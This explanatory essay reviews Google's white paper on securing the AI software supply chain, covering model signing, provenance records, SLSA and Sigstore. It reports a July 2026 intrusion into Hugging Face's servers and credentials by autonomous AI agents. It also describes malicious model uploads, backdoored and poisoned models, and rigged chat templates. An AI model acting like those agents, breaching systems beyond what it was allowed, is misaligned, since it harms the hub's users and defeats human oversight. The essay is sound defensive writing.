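# Google's "Securing the AI Software Supply Chain" and the signing of AI models

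## The problem the paper addresses

Software supply chain security protects a program on its way from the people who write it to the people who run it. Its methods include keeping signed records of how a program was made and signing the finished program so that any later change can be detected. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, argued that AI models and datasets need the same protection, and that existing tools can supply most of it. Google published the nine-author white paper in April 2024 as part of a series on its Secure AI Framework, the company's general guidance for building AI securely. The paper explains the basics of both fields because it is meant for AI practitioners who want to learn about security and security practitioners who want to learn about AI.

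### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Chaudhuri and colleagues start from a series of incidents in 2023 and early 2024. People downloaded what looked like free AI models from Hugging Face and got programs that could steal data or let an attacker into their machines. Hugging Face is the main model hub, a site where people share and download models. It had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* by Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026).

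Loading a model can run malicious code because a model file can hold ordinary program code beside the model itself. Pickle, a common Python format for saving data, lets a file carry commands that run as soon as someone loads it. The white paper links to *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, in which the security company JFrog counted about 100 models with harmful payloads. One, from a new user called baller423, connected the victim's computer to an outside server when loaded and gave whoever ran that server a command line. Those responsible may not have been criminals, since the server's address belonged to a Korean research network and the page of a near-identical model told people not to download it. JFrog judged that most of the supposedly malicious payloads on Hugging Face were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters to show that their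 code would run.

More recent cases look less innocent. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five used GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. Two had a Windows remote-access program hidden at the end of the file, past the point where loading software stops reading. Their uploader later changed the models' chat templates, the small scripts that prepare each prompt, so that the models' replies would include a request to run the command that unpacks the program. Five models is a tiny share of the hub, and the number of victims may be well below the 2,400 in the title because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

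Both baller423 and the uploader of those two GGUF files published models of their own, so neither had to break into a trusted publisher's account. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose checking that a model comes unaltered from the producer the user expects. This helps a user who has a particular producer in mind, but it does much less for someone trying out a stranger's model.

Hugging Face already offered a way to make that check with digital signatures. The signer makes a signature with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a file and that it is unchanged. The hub supports signing with GPG, a free and long-established encryption program. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that few people use it, probably because managing keys is laborious and easy to get wrong, and because signing slows down uploads. The steps in Hugging Face's *Signing commits with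 GPG* are indeed laborious: users generate a pair of keys, match the email address to their account, export the public key, paste it into their settings and configure their own software to sign.

Few people sign their models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million commits, or recorded sets of changes, that users made to Hugging Face models in 2023. Users had signed about 1,240 of them, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Hugging Face's commit signing also protected less than the white paper implies. Each signature covers only one commit, and a model's history can mix signed and unsigned ones. Hugging Face also did not publish its users' public keys and declined the researchers' request for them, so downloaders had to trust the site's own "Verified" badge.

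Key management is probably only part of the explanation. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires signatures, and publishers signed 97.1 percent of their files there in 2023. Docker Hub, which distributes packaged applications, has its own signing tool. Every signature that Schorlemmer and colleagues checked there was valid, but publishers had signed only 1.0 percent of what they uploaded. Good tools seem to help publishers sign correctly, but whether they sign at all seems to depend on the registry's rules. This matters for the white paper's proposal because it relies on an easier tool, Sigstore, a free service that spares developers from managing keys.

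### Attacks, vulnerabilities and two aims

A software supply chain is the series of steps that produces and delivers a piece of software. A developer writes code and combines it with dependencies, which are components that other people wrote. A process called a build turns the code and dependencies into a package, which the developer uploads to a repository. Someone else downloads the package and uses it, often as a component of another program. Chaudhuri and colleagues use the word artifact for any stored set of bits that goes into or comes out of a build, whether a program, a dataset or a model.

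"Securing the AI Software Supply Chain" distinguishes attacks from vulnerabilities, following Russ Cox, a Google engineer. An attack is a deliberate alteration of software before it reaches the user. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted malicious code in the update process of widely used network software, which gave them a way into thousands of companies and the US government. A vulnerability is usually an honest mistake. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a component that millions of Java applications and devices relied on. One of Log4j's features, added for innocent reasons, let an outsider run commands on a distant machine by typing a short text into a web form. The flaw took a long time to repair because Log4j often sat deep inside other software, sometimes twelve layers of dependencies down, and the layers in between might need their own updates before the fix could reach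 the program on top.

"Securing the AI Software Supply Chain" sets out two aims, one for each danger. To deal with vulnerabilities, an organisation needs to track dependencies, so that when a component turns out to have a flaw, it can quickly find everything that contains that component. To deal with attacks, it needs to detect tampering. The basic tool for this is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which in practice changes whenever the file changes. A hash or a signature can't stop anyone from altering an artifact, but it makes the artifact tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who checks can see that it has changed. Such checks help verify integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the artifact without authorisation.

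Famous attacks do not seem to lead developers to take up signing. In the registries they studied, Schorlemmer and colleagues found no discernible increase in signing after the SolarWinds attack or the government guidance that followed it.

### Training as a build

The white paper's central claim is that making an AI model closely resembles making a program. Google had published the idea in an October 2023 blog post, and Chaudhuri and colleagues work it out in detail. Training corresponds to the build step, and its inputs are the training data, the code that defines the model's structure, and the training framework, a library such as PyTorch or JAX that does the heavy computation. The model is the finished package, and its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during and after training. They then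 upload a checkpoint to a hub, where other people download it to run it or train it further.

If the comparison is sound, a model should be open to the same kinds of problems as a program, and the authors find risks at nearly every stage of its life cycle, starting with the data. Somebody may poison a dataset before or while a developer collects it. The people who label the examples may mislabel them on purpose, and a bug in an automatic labelling program may mislabel them by accident.

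Few developers train a large model from scratch, because it is expensive. Most adapt a pretrained model and inherit whatever its maker put in it, which may include a backdoor (hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off). Someone may also have altered the model between its original training and its reuse.

The framework used for training is complicated enough to contain flaws, and a faulty mathematical operation could affect every model that uses it. Attackers may also target the platform on which training runs. An organisation with a good record of which models ran there can then identify which ones to examine and perhaps retrain. People also take part in training by rating a model's answers, and a malicious rater can reward bad ones.

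Saving the trained model creates new opportunities for tampering. The code that writes a checkpoint could alter the weights, and so could quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights at lower precision. Quantization produces a new artifact, and "Securing the AI Software Supply Chain" calls for a separate record for it. Once the model is in storage, an insider could overwrite a few chosen weights, and an intruder who took over a model hub could do the same to models that thousands of people download.

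That last danger came close to happening in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the hub's servers, then reached internal datasets and several service credentials. The intruder was a system of autonomous AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but anyone who had downloaded an unsigned model that week had to trust that finding. The incident is a good argument for the white paper's recommendation that users verify signatures themselves, in case the hub has failed.

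The final danger comes at deployment, when developers may receive a different model from the one they expected or put an inadequately tested one into service.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chaudhuri and colleagues admit that AI development lacks several practices that make ordinary software easier to protect. Programmers keep code in version control systems, which log every change and let them restore earlier versions. The equivalent tools for data are immature, partly because datasets are so large. People clean, copy and extend a dataset without giving the result a new version number, so the dataset's name doesn't reliably identify its contents.

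Many organisations have a second programmer review each code change. Reviewing training data this way is expensive and sometimes impossible, because there is too much of it and it changes too often for anyone to check with confidence.

Ordinary software builds tend to follow a fixed script on a dedicated service, whereas training a model often involves improvised steps across several systems, with no central record of them. Training also depends on specialised chips, which make it harder to isolate the process from interference. It rarely comes close to the ideal for software builds, which is to use only declared inputs and produce the same output every time, so that anyone who doubts a build can repeat it and compare the results.

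A programmer who finds a bug can usually just rebuild the program, but training runs are so long and expensive that many training libraries let engineers load new data or code into a run already under way. Each point where they can do this is another place where something unwanted can get in, and a record of the training has to cover it.

All of this makes it harder to establish provenance, the record of what went into an artifact and who made it, where and how. It hinders signing much less, because a finished model is a set of files no matter how untidy its training was. A year and a half after the white paper, Chuvakin (2025) restated its case for Google Cloud in *Same same but also different* and warned against applying the risk models of ordinary software to AI unchanged.

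### Models as opaque programs

Chaudhuri and colleagues also support their proposal by arguing that models are harder to inspect than ordinary software. They regard a model as a program, similar to bytecode, the intermediate code that other software interprets as it runs. With enough effort, an analyst can take an ordinary program apart and work out what it does. A model has too many weights for anyone to determine its behaviour by reading them, the authors argue, and testing covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A buyer who cannot find out what a model will do by examining it must rely on knowing where it came from and what went into it.

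This reasoning applies to the weights, but most of the incidents above did not involve them. Inspection works well enough on malicious code packaged with a model. JFrog's researchers extracted the baller423 payload from its file with an analysis tool, and Düzgün released a scanner that finds hidden bytes and rigged templates in GGUF files without running anything. The white paper's better example is PoisonGPT, which a scan for malicious code would not have caught. Its makers edited a popular model so that it spread misinformation, then uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name as a proof of concept.

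### What the paper leaves out

In a footnote, "Securing the AI Software Supply Chain" excludes confidentiality, privacy and the quality of a model's behaviour, which separate white papers are to cover. A biased or unreliable model can therefore have a complete record and a valid signature, because these show how the model was made and whether it has changed.

Confidentiality means that nobody has read or copied an artifact without authorization. It is easy to confuse with integrity because a single break-in can damage both. In April 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz described how they had uploaded a rigged copy of the language model GPT-2 to Hugging Face and run commands on the hub's servers. From there, an attacker could have reached other customers' models and copied their weights without altering a single file, so every hash and signature would still match. The researchers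 also found that they could overwrite other customers' applications in a shared internal store, which would be a breach of integrity that signatures could expose.

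## Provenance: a record of how a model was made

A signature on a finished model can show that nobody has changed the files since signing, but it can't show how the model was made. Chaudhuri and colleagues rely on provenance for that. A full provenance record would identify the training data, the code, the framework and its version, any pretrained model it started from, the system that ran the training and the account that started the job. It would also contain the hash of the finished files, which ties the record to a particular model.

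*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives a more formal definition. An integrity claim has the form "model X has this hash, according to A", and a provenance claim has the form "process P made model X from inputs I, according to A". A signature proves that A made the claim, but A may be lying or mistaken. CoSAI therefore leaves users to decide whose claims to accept, and to stop trusting signers they catch making a false claim.

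Provenance overlaps with lineage and the software bill of materials (SBOM). Lineage, a term from machine learning, covers the transformations applied to datasets before training, and the resulting models. Provenance adds signatures for the inputs and outputs, and details of the infrastructure. An SBOM lists what is in a program but leaves out how the developer built it.

A model card is a short public description of a model, its uses and its training. Publishers write their own model cards, and nothing stops them from lying, as Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025). An ML-BOM extends the SBOM to machine learning, and CycloneDX, a widely used SBOM format, includes one. Chaudhuri and colleagues doubt that anyone needs ML-BOMs, because provenance can hold the supply chain information and model cards usually hold the rest.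 They say they may change their minds.

### Why the build system should write the record

Chaudhuri and colleagues consider provenance useful for supply chain security only if it is tamper-evident. For that, they require a trusted build system to generate the record during the build, in an isolated environment protected from interference, and to sign it.

Suppose instead that an engineer fills in the record afterwards and signs it with a personal key. The signature would expose later edits by other people, but it would not reveal that the engineer had forgotten something, deliberately left out a dataset, or swapped the model before describing it.

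Google developed this approach in Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg is the system that runs software across Google's data centres. Google first built BAB to stop a malicious employee, or an outsider who has taken over an employee's computer, from changing the code that runs there without anyone else's approval.

In the process Google described in May 2024, at least one other engineer must approve a code change. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a record of its sources, dependencies, settings and hashes. Each service has a policy that specifies what code may run under its identity, and changing the policy also requires review. When someone tries to start the program, even if they have permission to start programs, Borg checks it against the policy before issuing the credentials it needs to reach other systems. BAB rechecks running programs at least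 once a day.

Engineers can override the check in an emergency, which alerts the central security team and leaves a log with their justification. Services that don't handle sensitive data can have looser policies or turn BAB off. Google also acknowledges that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine learning code, so it uses "alternative controls" there, which it doesn't specify. One of BAB's main safeguards was therefore already hard to apply to machine learning, the field to which the white paper proposes extending BAB.

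### SLSA and its levels

Google released a public version of BAB in 2021 as SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"). It soon donated the framework to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) set out four levels. The highest required two people to review every change and the build to be hermetic. A hermetic build can use only declared inputs, which guarantees that the record's list of dependencies is complete. Version 1.0, released in 2023, dropped both requirements and concentrated on the build. The table summarises the current levels from SLSA's *Build*.

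| Build level | What it requires | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | A consistent build process and an automatic record of who built the package, how and from what | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code | Anyone willing to forge the record, which may be incomplete or unsigned |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record, and users who check that it is authentic | Tampering after the build; also deters people who could lose their jobs or face prosecution | Someone who interferes with the build while it runs |
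| 3 | A hardened platform on which builds cannot influence one another or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build by insiders, people with stolen credentials or other users of the platform | An attacker who can exploit a serious flaw in the platform |

The SolarWinds attack shows why the step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters. The intruders inserted malicious code during the build, so a compromised Level 2 platform could have signed an authentic record of the tampered program.

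Even at Level 3, SLSA does not cover the quality of the code or organisations that deliberately publish harmful software. An artifact's level is also independent of its dependencies' levels, so a Level 3 model could depend on a Level 0 framework.

In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that work was under way on two new SLSA tracks: a source track to protect code before the build and a dependency track for outside components. SLSA released the source track in November 2025 as part of version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), which it still lists as current. The track covers how developers write, review and manage source code. In the late draft described in SLSA's *What's new*, Level 2 focuses on the code's history and provenance, and Level 3 on continuous enforcement of technical controls.

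SLSA's dependency track, still a draft, would grade how an organisation takes in other people's components. At Level 1 the organisation keeps an inventory. At Level 2 it brings components in through a controlled route and signs a record of the checks it made. At Level 3 nobody can bypass that route, and a hostile component cannot corrupt the record. Another draft track would help detect tampering with the computers that run builds. A fourth build level, which might restore a complete list of inputs, is only an idea in SLSA's *Future directions*.

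### Google's plan for models

When the white paper appeared, Google was adopting SLSA for its own models. Under the plan, a signed record ties each model to the service account (an identity that belongs to an application rather than a person) that trained it. If an insider later overwrites some of the weights, the model's hash no longer matches the record. The insider could write a new record, but would have to sign it with the key that Google expects.

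This protects a model after training. It would do much less against someone who can run jobs under the right service account, or who slips bad data into a legitimate training run, because the resulting model would have a valid record.

In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a later paper in the same Google series, Grzelak, Olive and Pande recommend tamper-evident provenance for datasets and signatures for models. They do not say whether Google finished the work it described in 2024.

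The higher SLSA levels are especially hard to reach for models. They require that the person who starts a build not control the program that writes its record. Many software developers can meet this requirement by using a hosted build service. For models, Chaudhuri and colleagues think someone would have to create reusable training systems that work with specialised chips and can isolate long training runs.

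Trusted hardware, which isolates a computation and can certify what ran, may eventually help. *Atlas* (2025) presents a prototype that uses such hardware to track provenance through a model's life cycle. Its developers tested it by fine-tuning two models, BERT (a language model from 2018) and one that ranks search results. Both are far smaller than today's leading models, so the tests don't show whether the method is practical for the leading ones.

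### Three ways to capture provenance

Before an organisation can record provenance, it needs to give every version of a dataset or model a unique identifier and make sure that nobody alters that version afterwards. Google's internal catalogue assigns these identifiers and stores each version's hash, owner, format and location. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to record how the versions are related.

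With explicit logging, the libraries that load data and save checkpoints make an entry each time a job uses them. These entries are easy to interpret because they refer directly to datasets and models. But a job that reads a file without using these libraries leaves no entry.

Harvesting infrastructure logs has the opposite strengths. Low-level logs can record every time a program opens a file, so they miss very little. But a log might show only that a job opened 40,000 files, and someone would then have to work out that these files were the March version of a particular dataset. Google was exploring this method because it already had comprehensive logs of data access.

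An execution sandbox is the most secure option. Each job declares its inputs and outputs in advance, and the sandbox blocks access to anything else while recording what the job uses. Logs, by contrast, can reveal an undeclared dataset only after a job has read it. But an organisation has to make every team run its jobs in the sandbox, and Chaudhuri and colleagues expect full isolation of training to be difficult and costly. They suggest that harvested logs might fill some of the gaps in a less strictly isolated system.

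### Recording a dataset's name or every example

A provenance record can identify training data by only the dataset's name or web address. This takes almost no effort and lets an organisation find every model whose record mentions that dataset, but it cannot show whether the contents have changed. Adding a single hash of the whole dataset would reveal any change, though anyone checking whether the dataset contained a particular document would still need a full copy.

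The most detailed option is to commit to every example. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes doing this with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each example, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats until only one value remains, called the Merkle root. Changing any example would change the root, so by signing the root the developer commits to all of them.

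To prove that a document was in the dataset, the developer reveals the few other hashes that a checker must combine with the document's own hash to calculate the root. For n documents, this takes about log₂ n hashes. Sharif's sample record covers 15 million documents, so a proof would need about 24 hashes, or less than 800 bytes, and would not reveal the other documents. Storing a 32-byte hash for every document would take about 480 megabytes, which is small next to the data itself, but the developer also has to process every document and keep the dataset fixed. The method therefore suits a published collection of texts better than constantly growing search logs.

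Meiklejohn and colleagues also want developers to be able to prove that a document was absent, which could help in copyright disputes. One standard technique is to sort the hashes, so that a developer can prove one is missing by showing the two neighbouring hashes it would fall between. This would rule out only an exact copy, because changing one character produces a different hash.

A developer could still commit to one dataset and train on another. Some researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a model learned from, but these generally require giving the checker the whole dataset, which is a problem for developers who want to keep their data confidential. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that had scaled to large models. In October 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification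 for Large Machine Learning Models* still listed efficiently linking data records to trained models as an open problem, so for now users have to trust the system that wrote the record.

### Tracing a faulty framework

The white paper's best argument for provenance may be how much it helps when something goes wrong. Imagine a company that trains a base model and fine-tunes it once for customer support and once for legal work. It then quantizes the legal model to run on laptops. Its records look like this:

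| Model | Made from | Software used |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | Framework 5.0 |
| Support | Base and support chats | Framework 5.1 |
| Legal | Base and contracts | Framework 5.2 |
| Legal-small | Legal | Quantizer 1.3 |

Suppose version 5.2 of the framework turns out to perform a mathematical operation incorrectly. A search for that version finds only Legal, but following the records forward from Legal also leads to Legal-small. The company should examine both models, but Base and Support need no work. If the fault affected Legal and Legal-small, the company can fine-tune Legal again from Base with a corrected framework and quantize the result.

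A fault in version 5.0 would be far more expensive to fix. Only Base used that version, but the other three models descend from Base. The company would use the records to flag all four, and might have to retrain Base, repeat both fine-tunings and quantize the new legal model.

Legal-small is the easiest model to miss because its record does not mention the framework. If nobody had recorded the quantization, the company might fix Legal and leave the faulty Legal-small running on its laptops. Following these links by hand would be impractical in a large organisation. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend GUAC, an open-source tool that combines supply chain records into a searchable graph.

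The search also depends on complete records. SLSA's original top level guaranteed a complete list of dependencies by requiring hermetic builds, but none of the current build levels guarantees one, so a company could reach Level 3 and still fail to find every model that used a faulty component.

### How much the records solve

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that BAB and SLSA address "nearly every risk discussed in this paper", and that cataloguing data takes care of the rest. They reasonably describe which tools might help with which problems, but they were too optimistic about what the tools could do for AI in 2024, as their own list of open questions shows. They had not settled what provenance for models and data should contain, what format it should use or whether developers should sign datasets. They also asked how to keep untrusted sources out of training and how to prevent tampering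 with a record before anyone signs it. Preventing such tampering is a large part of what Level 3 is supposed to achieve.

The claim is weakest for data. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that Google's data provenance could not yet show whether anyone had tampered with a dataset. Even perfect records would not show that a document was already malicious when the developer collected it. Sharif cites research suggesting that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a language model of any size. A record could list all 250 among millions of others without giving anyone a reason to look at them. It would become useful once someone had discovered the poisoning and needed to know which models to retrain.

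Standards bodies have since answered some of these questions. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) recommends that a training data record list each source and its version, hashes, token counts and every transformation. Developers should also record the proportions in which they mixed the sources, because changing these can alter a model's behaviour even if the documents stay the same. The guidance on what to record is useful, but it does not establish a common format.

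Signing has advanced faster than provenance. OpenSSF has a standard for signing models, but in September 2025 CoSAI still described support for signed provenance as a goal for future releases of the accompanying software. Speakers at an OpenSSF (2025) event proposed extending the project to datasets.

The choice between ML-BOMs and provenance also remains open. Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX, another SBOM format, describe a model's lineage without cryptographic verification, although a developer could sign such a file separately. He proposes instead a chain of signed records, from the training data through the weights and any quantized version to each answer the model gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before. He submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets standards for the internet. The draft had reached its second version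 by August 2026, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), but was still an individual submission that no part of the IETF had adopted.

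## Model signing: detecting changes to the files

A developer can sign a model without any record of its training. For models shared between organisations, Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing with Sigstore.

### How Sigstore works

Where GPG makes signers look after their own keys, Sigstore relies on an account that they already have, for example with Google or GitHub. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process:

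1. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in to the account, and the account provider issues a token that confirms the signer's email address. An automated job can use a service account.
3. The software sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate linking the key to the identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
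4. The software signs the artifact's hash and throws the private key away.
5. It adds the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log whose entries nobody is supposed to be able to change or delete.

To verify the artifact, a user's software checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected signer, and that the log contains the entry. Because the log shows that the signing happened while the ten-minute certificate was valid, the signature remains good after the certificate expires.

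This removes most of the work that seems to discourage people from using GPG. The signer has no long-lived key to store, replace or distribute, and a thief who later copies the signer's disk won't find one. But the signer still has to protect the account, because anyone who takes it over can get a genuine certificate and sign anything in the owner's name.

The log makes this kind of misuse visible. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that a certificate obtained through a compromised account is useless unless it appears in a public log, where the owner can find it. If a company has signed three models this month and the log lists four under its name, the company knows that someone has misused its account and can warn users about the model it didn't sign. This works only if the company watches the log, and anyone who checked that model before the warning would have seen a valid signature.

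The log contains hashes and identities, so it does not reveal a model's weights, but it does show who signed something and when. A company that wants to keep that information confidential can run its own private Sigstore service.

### Google's proposals for models

Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish a model's trainer, the identity that starts the training job, from its publisher, the identity that uploads the result to a hub. An insider could tamper with the model while it is in storage between these two steps. If only the publisher signs, the signature will cover the altered files, but later users can detect the changes if the trainer signs as soon as training ends.

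Tampering can also happen during training. When a long run is interrupted, it restarts from a saved checkpoint, so an attacker who alters that checkpoint can make the run continue from corrupted weights. Google's signing library can sign every checkpoint to prevent this. The option is off by default because checkpoints can be huge and signing them slows training.

Google planned to build signing into training frameworks, so saving a model would also sign it. Since some frameworks might not support this, hubs could offer to sign models at upload instead of rejecting unsigned ones. A hub could also verify signatures and show the result on the model's page, although Chaudhuri and colleagues want users to verify signatures themselves too.

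CoSAI similarly recommends verifying a model straight after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. It also suggests combining signatures with other rules, such as a ban on pickle files, which can be dangerous even when signed.

### The academic argument

Meiklejohn and colleagues argued for signing models in their position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Two of the six authors, Sarah Meiklejohn and Mihai Maruseac, also worked on the white paper, so the position paper is a fuller statement of Google's argument rather than an independent test of it.

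Meiklejohn and colleagues compare model signing to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. It followed a 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates. The logs can't stop a company from issuing a false certificate, but they let the website's owner discover it. The researchers think that attacks on models are similarly hard to prevent, because many rely on lookalike names or stolen credentials, and that hubs should therefore concentrate on detection. A public log would also help users confirm that they have the same version of a model as everyone else. Without that check, a compromised hub could send an altered copy to one chosen victim.

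"Securing the AI Software Supply Chain" considers three objections: that model supply chains are not the most urgent problem, that the tools are still changing too quickly, and that protection would add too much overhead. To deal with changing tools, it proposes adding signing to model hubs first, which avoids altering every training framework. Its measurements of the overhead are largely reassuring. Its case for urgency is weaker as an argument for signing in particular, because many of the attacks it cites involved files that strangers had uploaded themselves.

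### One signature for all the files

Google, Nvidia and the AI security company HiddenLayer developed the signing software within OpenSSF. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version on April 4 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The signature format became a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), on June 25, when Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

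A model usually consists of several files, which makes it awkward to sign. If a publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine validly signed files from different versions, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. Signing the whole model as a single block prevents this, but a user who needs only one of the files has to download and check all of them.

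With OMS, the publisher instead signs a list of all the files and their hashes. If a hub offers the same weights in two formats, a user can check just the one they need. The list and signature go in a separate file, so OMS works with any model format and leaves the model unchanged.

Publishers can sign with Sigstore, a conventional certificate or a bare key. This makes OMS easier to adopt for companies that already have signing systems. But a publisher who chooses a certificate or bare key has to manage keys, and the signature doesn't come with an entry in Sigstore's public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default.

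### An example with three files

Suppose a lab signs a model made up of weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. An attacker then changes one byte of the configuration file on the hub. The table uses invented, shortened hashes.

| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Configuration | a94f | 03bd |
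| Tokenizer | 5e20 | 5e20 |

If an attacker changes the configuration file but not the signed list of hashes, the signature on the list is still valid. But when the verifier hashes the downloaded files, the configuration file's hash doesn't match the one on the list, so the model fails verification. Deleting the file also makes verification fail. When Red Hat signed a copy of an IBM model and then removed its configuration file, the software reported a mismatch.

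The attacker could try to hide the change by replacing a94f with 03bd in the list. All three hashes would then match, but the lab's signature would not be valid for the altered list.

An attacker could also sign the altered list with their own account. Sigstore would issue a genuine certificate, the signature would be valid and every hash would match, but the name on the certificate would be wrong. Users of the verification command for Sigstore signatures must therefore state the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for it, because accepting any valid signature would mean accepting the attacker's.

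The user therefore needs a reliable way to learn which identity to expect. If they copy it from the model's page on the hub, an intruder who controls the hub can change the page as well as the model.

### The cost of hashing large models

To hash a model, a computer has to read every byte of it. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed this on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
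|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14 GB | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 2 minutes 48 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes 21 seconds |

The signature takes about half a second whatever the model's size. Nearly all the remaining time goes to hashing, which becomes much slower once a model no longer fits in memory and the computer has to read it from disk. The 70B model took over 100 times as long as the 8B model, although it was only about nine times as large.

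Half an hour adds little to the time needed to train a very large model. It is a bigger problem for a company that checks the model every time it starts a new server, but the company can avoid much of the delay. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) tested 140 GB of files, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Downloading them took 37 minutes. Hashing them afterwards added 20 minutes, or 53 percent, because the computer had to read everything again, while hashing them during the download added less than 0.1 percent.

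In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) propose moving hashing to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. They split a model into blocks that a GPU can hash simultaneously. Their fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor.

The top figure is for the hash function SHA-3. For SHA-256, a common choice for signing models, the gain on the same GPU was smaller, at most about 30-fold, because ordinary processors have special instructions for it. The tests also compared the GPU with software that hashes a model in one sequence from start to finish, but Meiklejohn and colleagues had already made hashing faster on ordinary processors by splitting large files into pieces. The largest model in the Sentry tests had only 1.6 billion parameters, so the benefit for today's largest models is uncertain.

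Where GPU hashing happens may matter more than its speed, because it checks the weights after their last move. If they are checked on disk instead, someone could change them before they load. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, hashing on the GPU reduces the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. The paper also proposes protecting the checking process from tampering, but this depends on a secure hardware link between processor and GPU that was not yet available.

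### Who signs

Nvidia is the clearest example of adoption. It has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models carry a badge, and users can verify them with free software.

Nvidia's approach differs from the white paper's in several ways. Users check its signatures against a company certificate rather than a Sigstore identity, so they don't seem to get the benefit of the public log. Nvidia also signs just before publication, so its signatures don't cover the period between training and release. Its signed models include a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose signature shows that the files came from Nvidia, not that they match what Meta released. Nvidia tells users to download the certificate from NGC itself, so an intruder who controlled NGC might be able to replace the model, signature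 and certificate together, and only users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

It is less clear what Kaggle, Google's model hub, has done. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) reports that OMS had been "integrated" into Kaggle, but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. Prototype seems the better description. The case study gives no number of signed models, and two later papers, Kliukovkin's and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite Nvidia's catalogue as their example of adoption without mentioning Kaggle.

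In the Kaggle design, authors upload models as usual and the hub signs them automatically under the author's Kaggle identity. Most authors might never notice the signing, but it gives weaker protection than a signature made by the trainer. Someone who stole an author's login could upload a malicious model and get a valid signature for it. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that researchers once found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, so this is a realistic danger. An intruder who took over the hub's signing system might be able to sign altered models in anyone's name. Even users who verified the signatures themselves would not be protected, although the public log would contain evidence of the fraud.

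Hugging Face matters most because of its size, and it still relies on GPG for its built-in signing. The OMS software is designed to work with Hugging Face, but no one seems to have announced that the hub has adopted it. Publishers can already upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file beside the model, though there doesn't seem to be a published count of how many do. The closest measurement is the tiny GPG signing rate that Schorlemmer and colleagues found for 2023, before OMS existed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release, including its templates and configuration files.

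Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could lead to more signed models. Nvidia would be able to set the rules for the largest hub, and registries that require signatures get far more of them.

### Who checks

A signature protects only the people who check it, and checking has advanced more slowly. In July 2026, Kliukovkin found that checking models as they download was still a manual task in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

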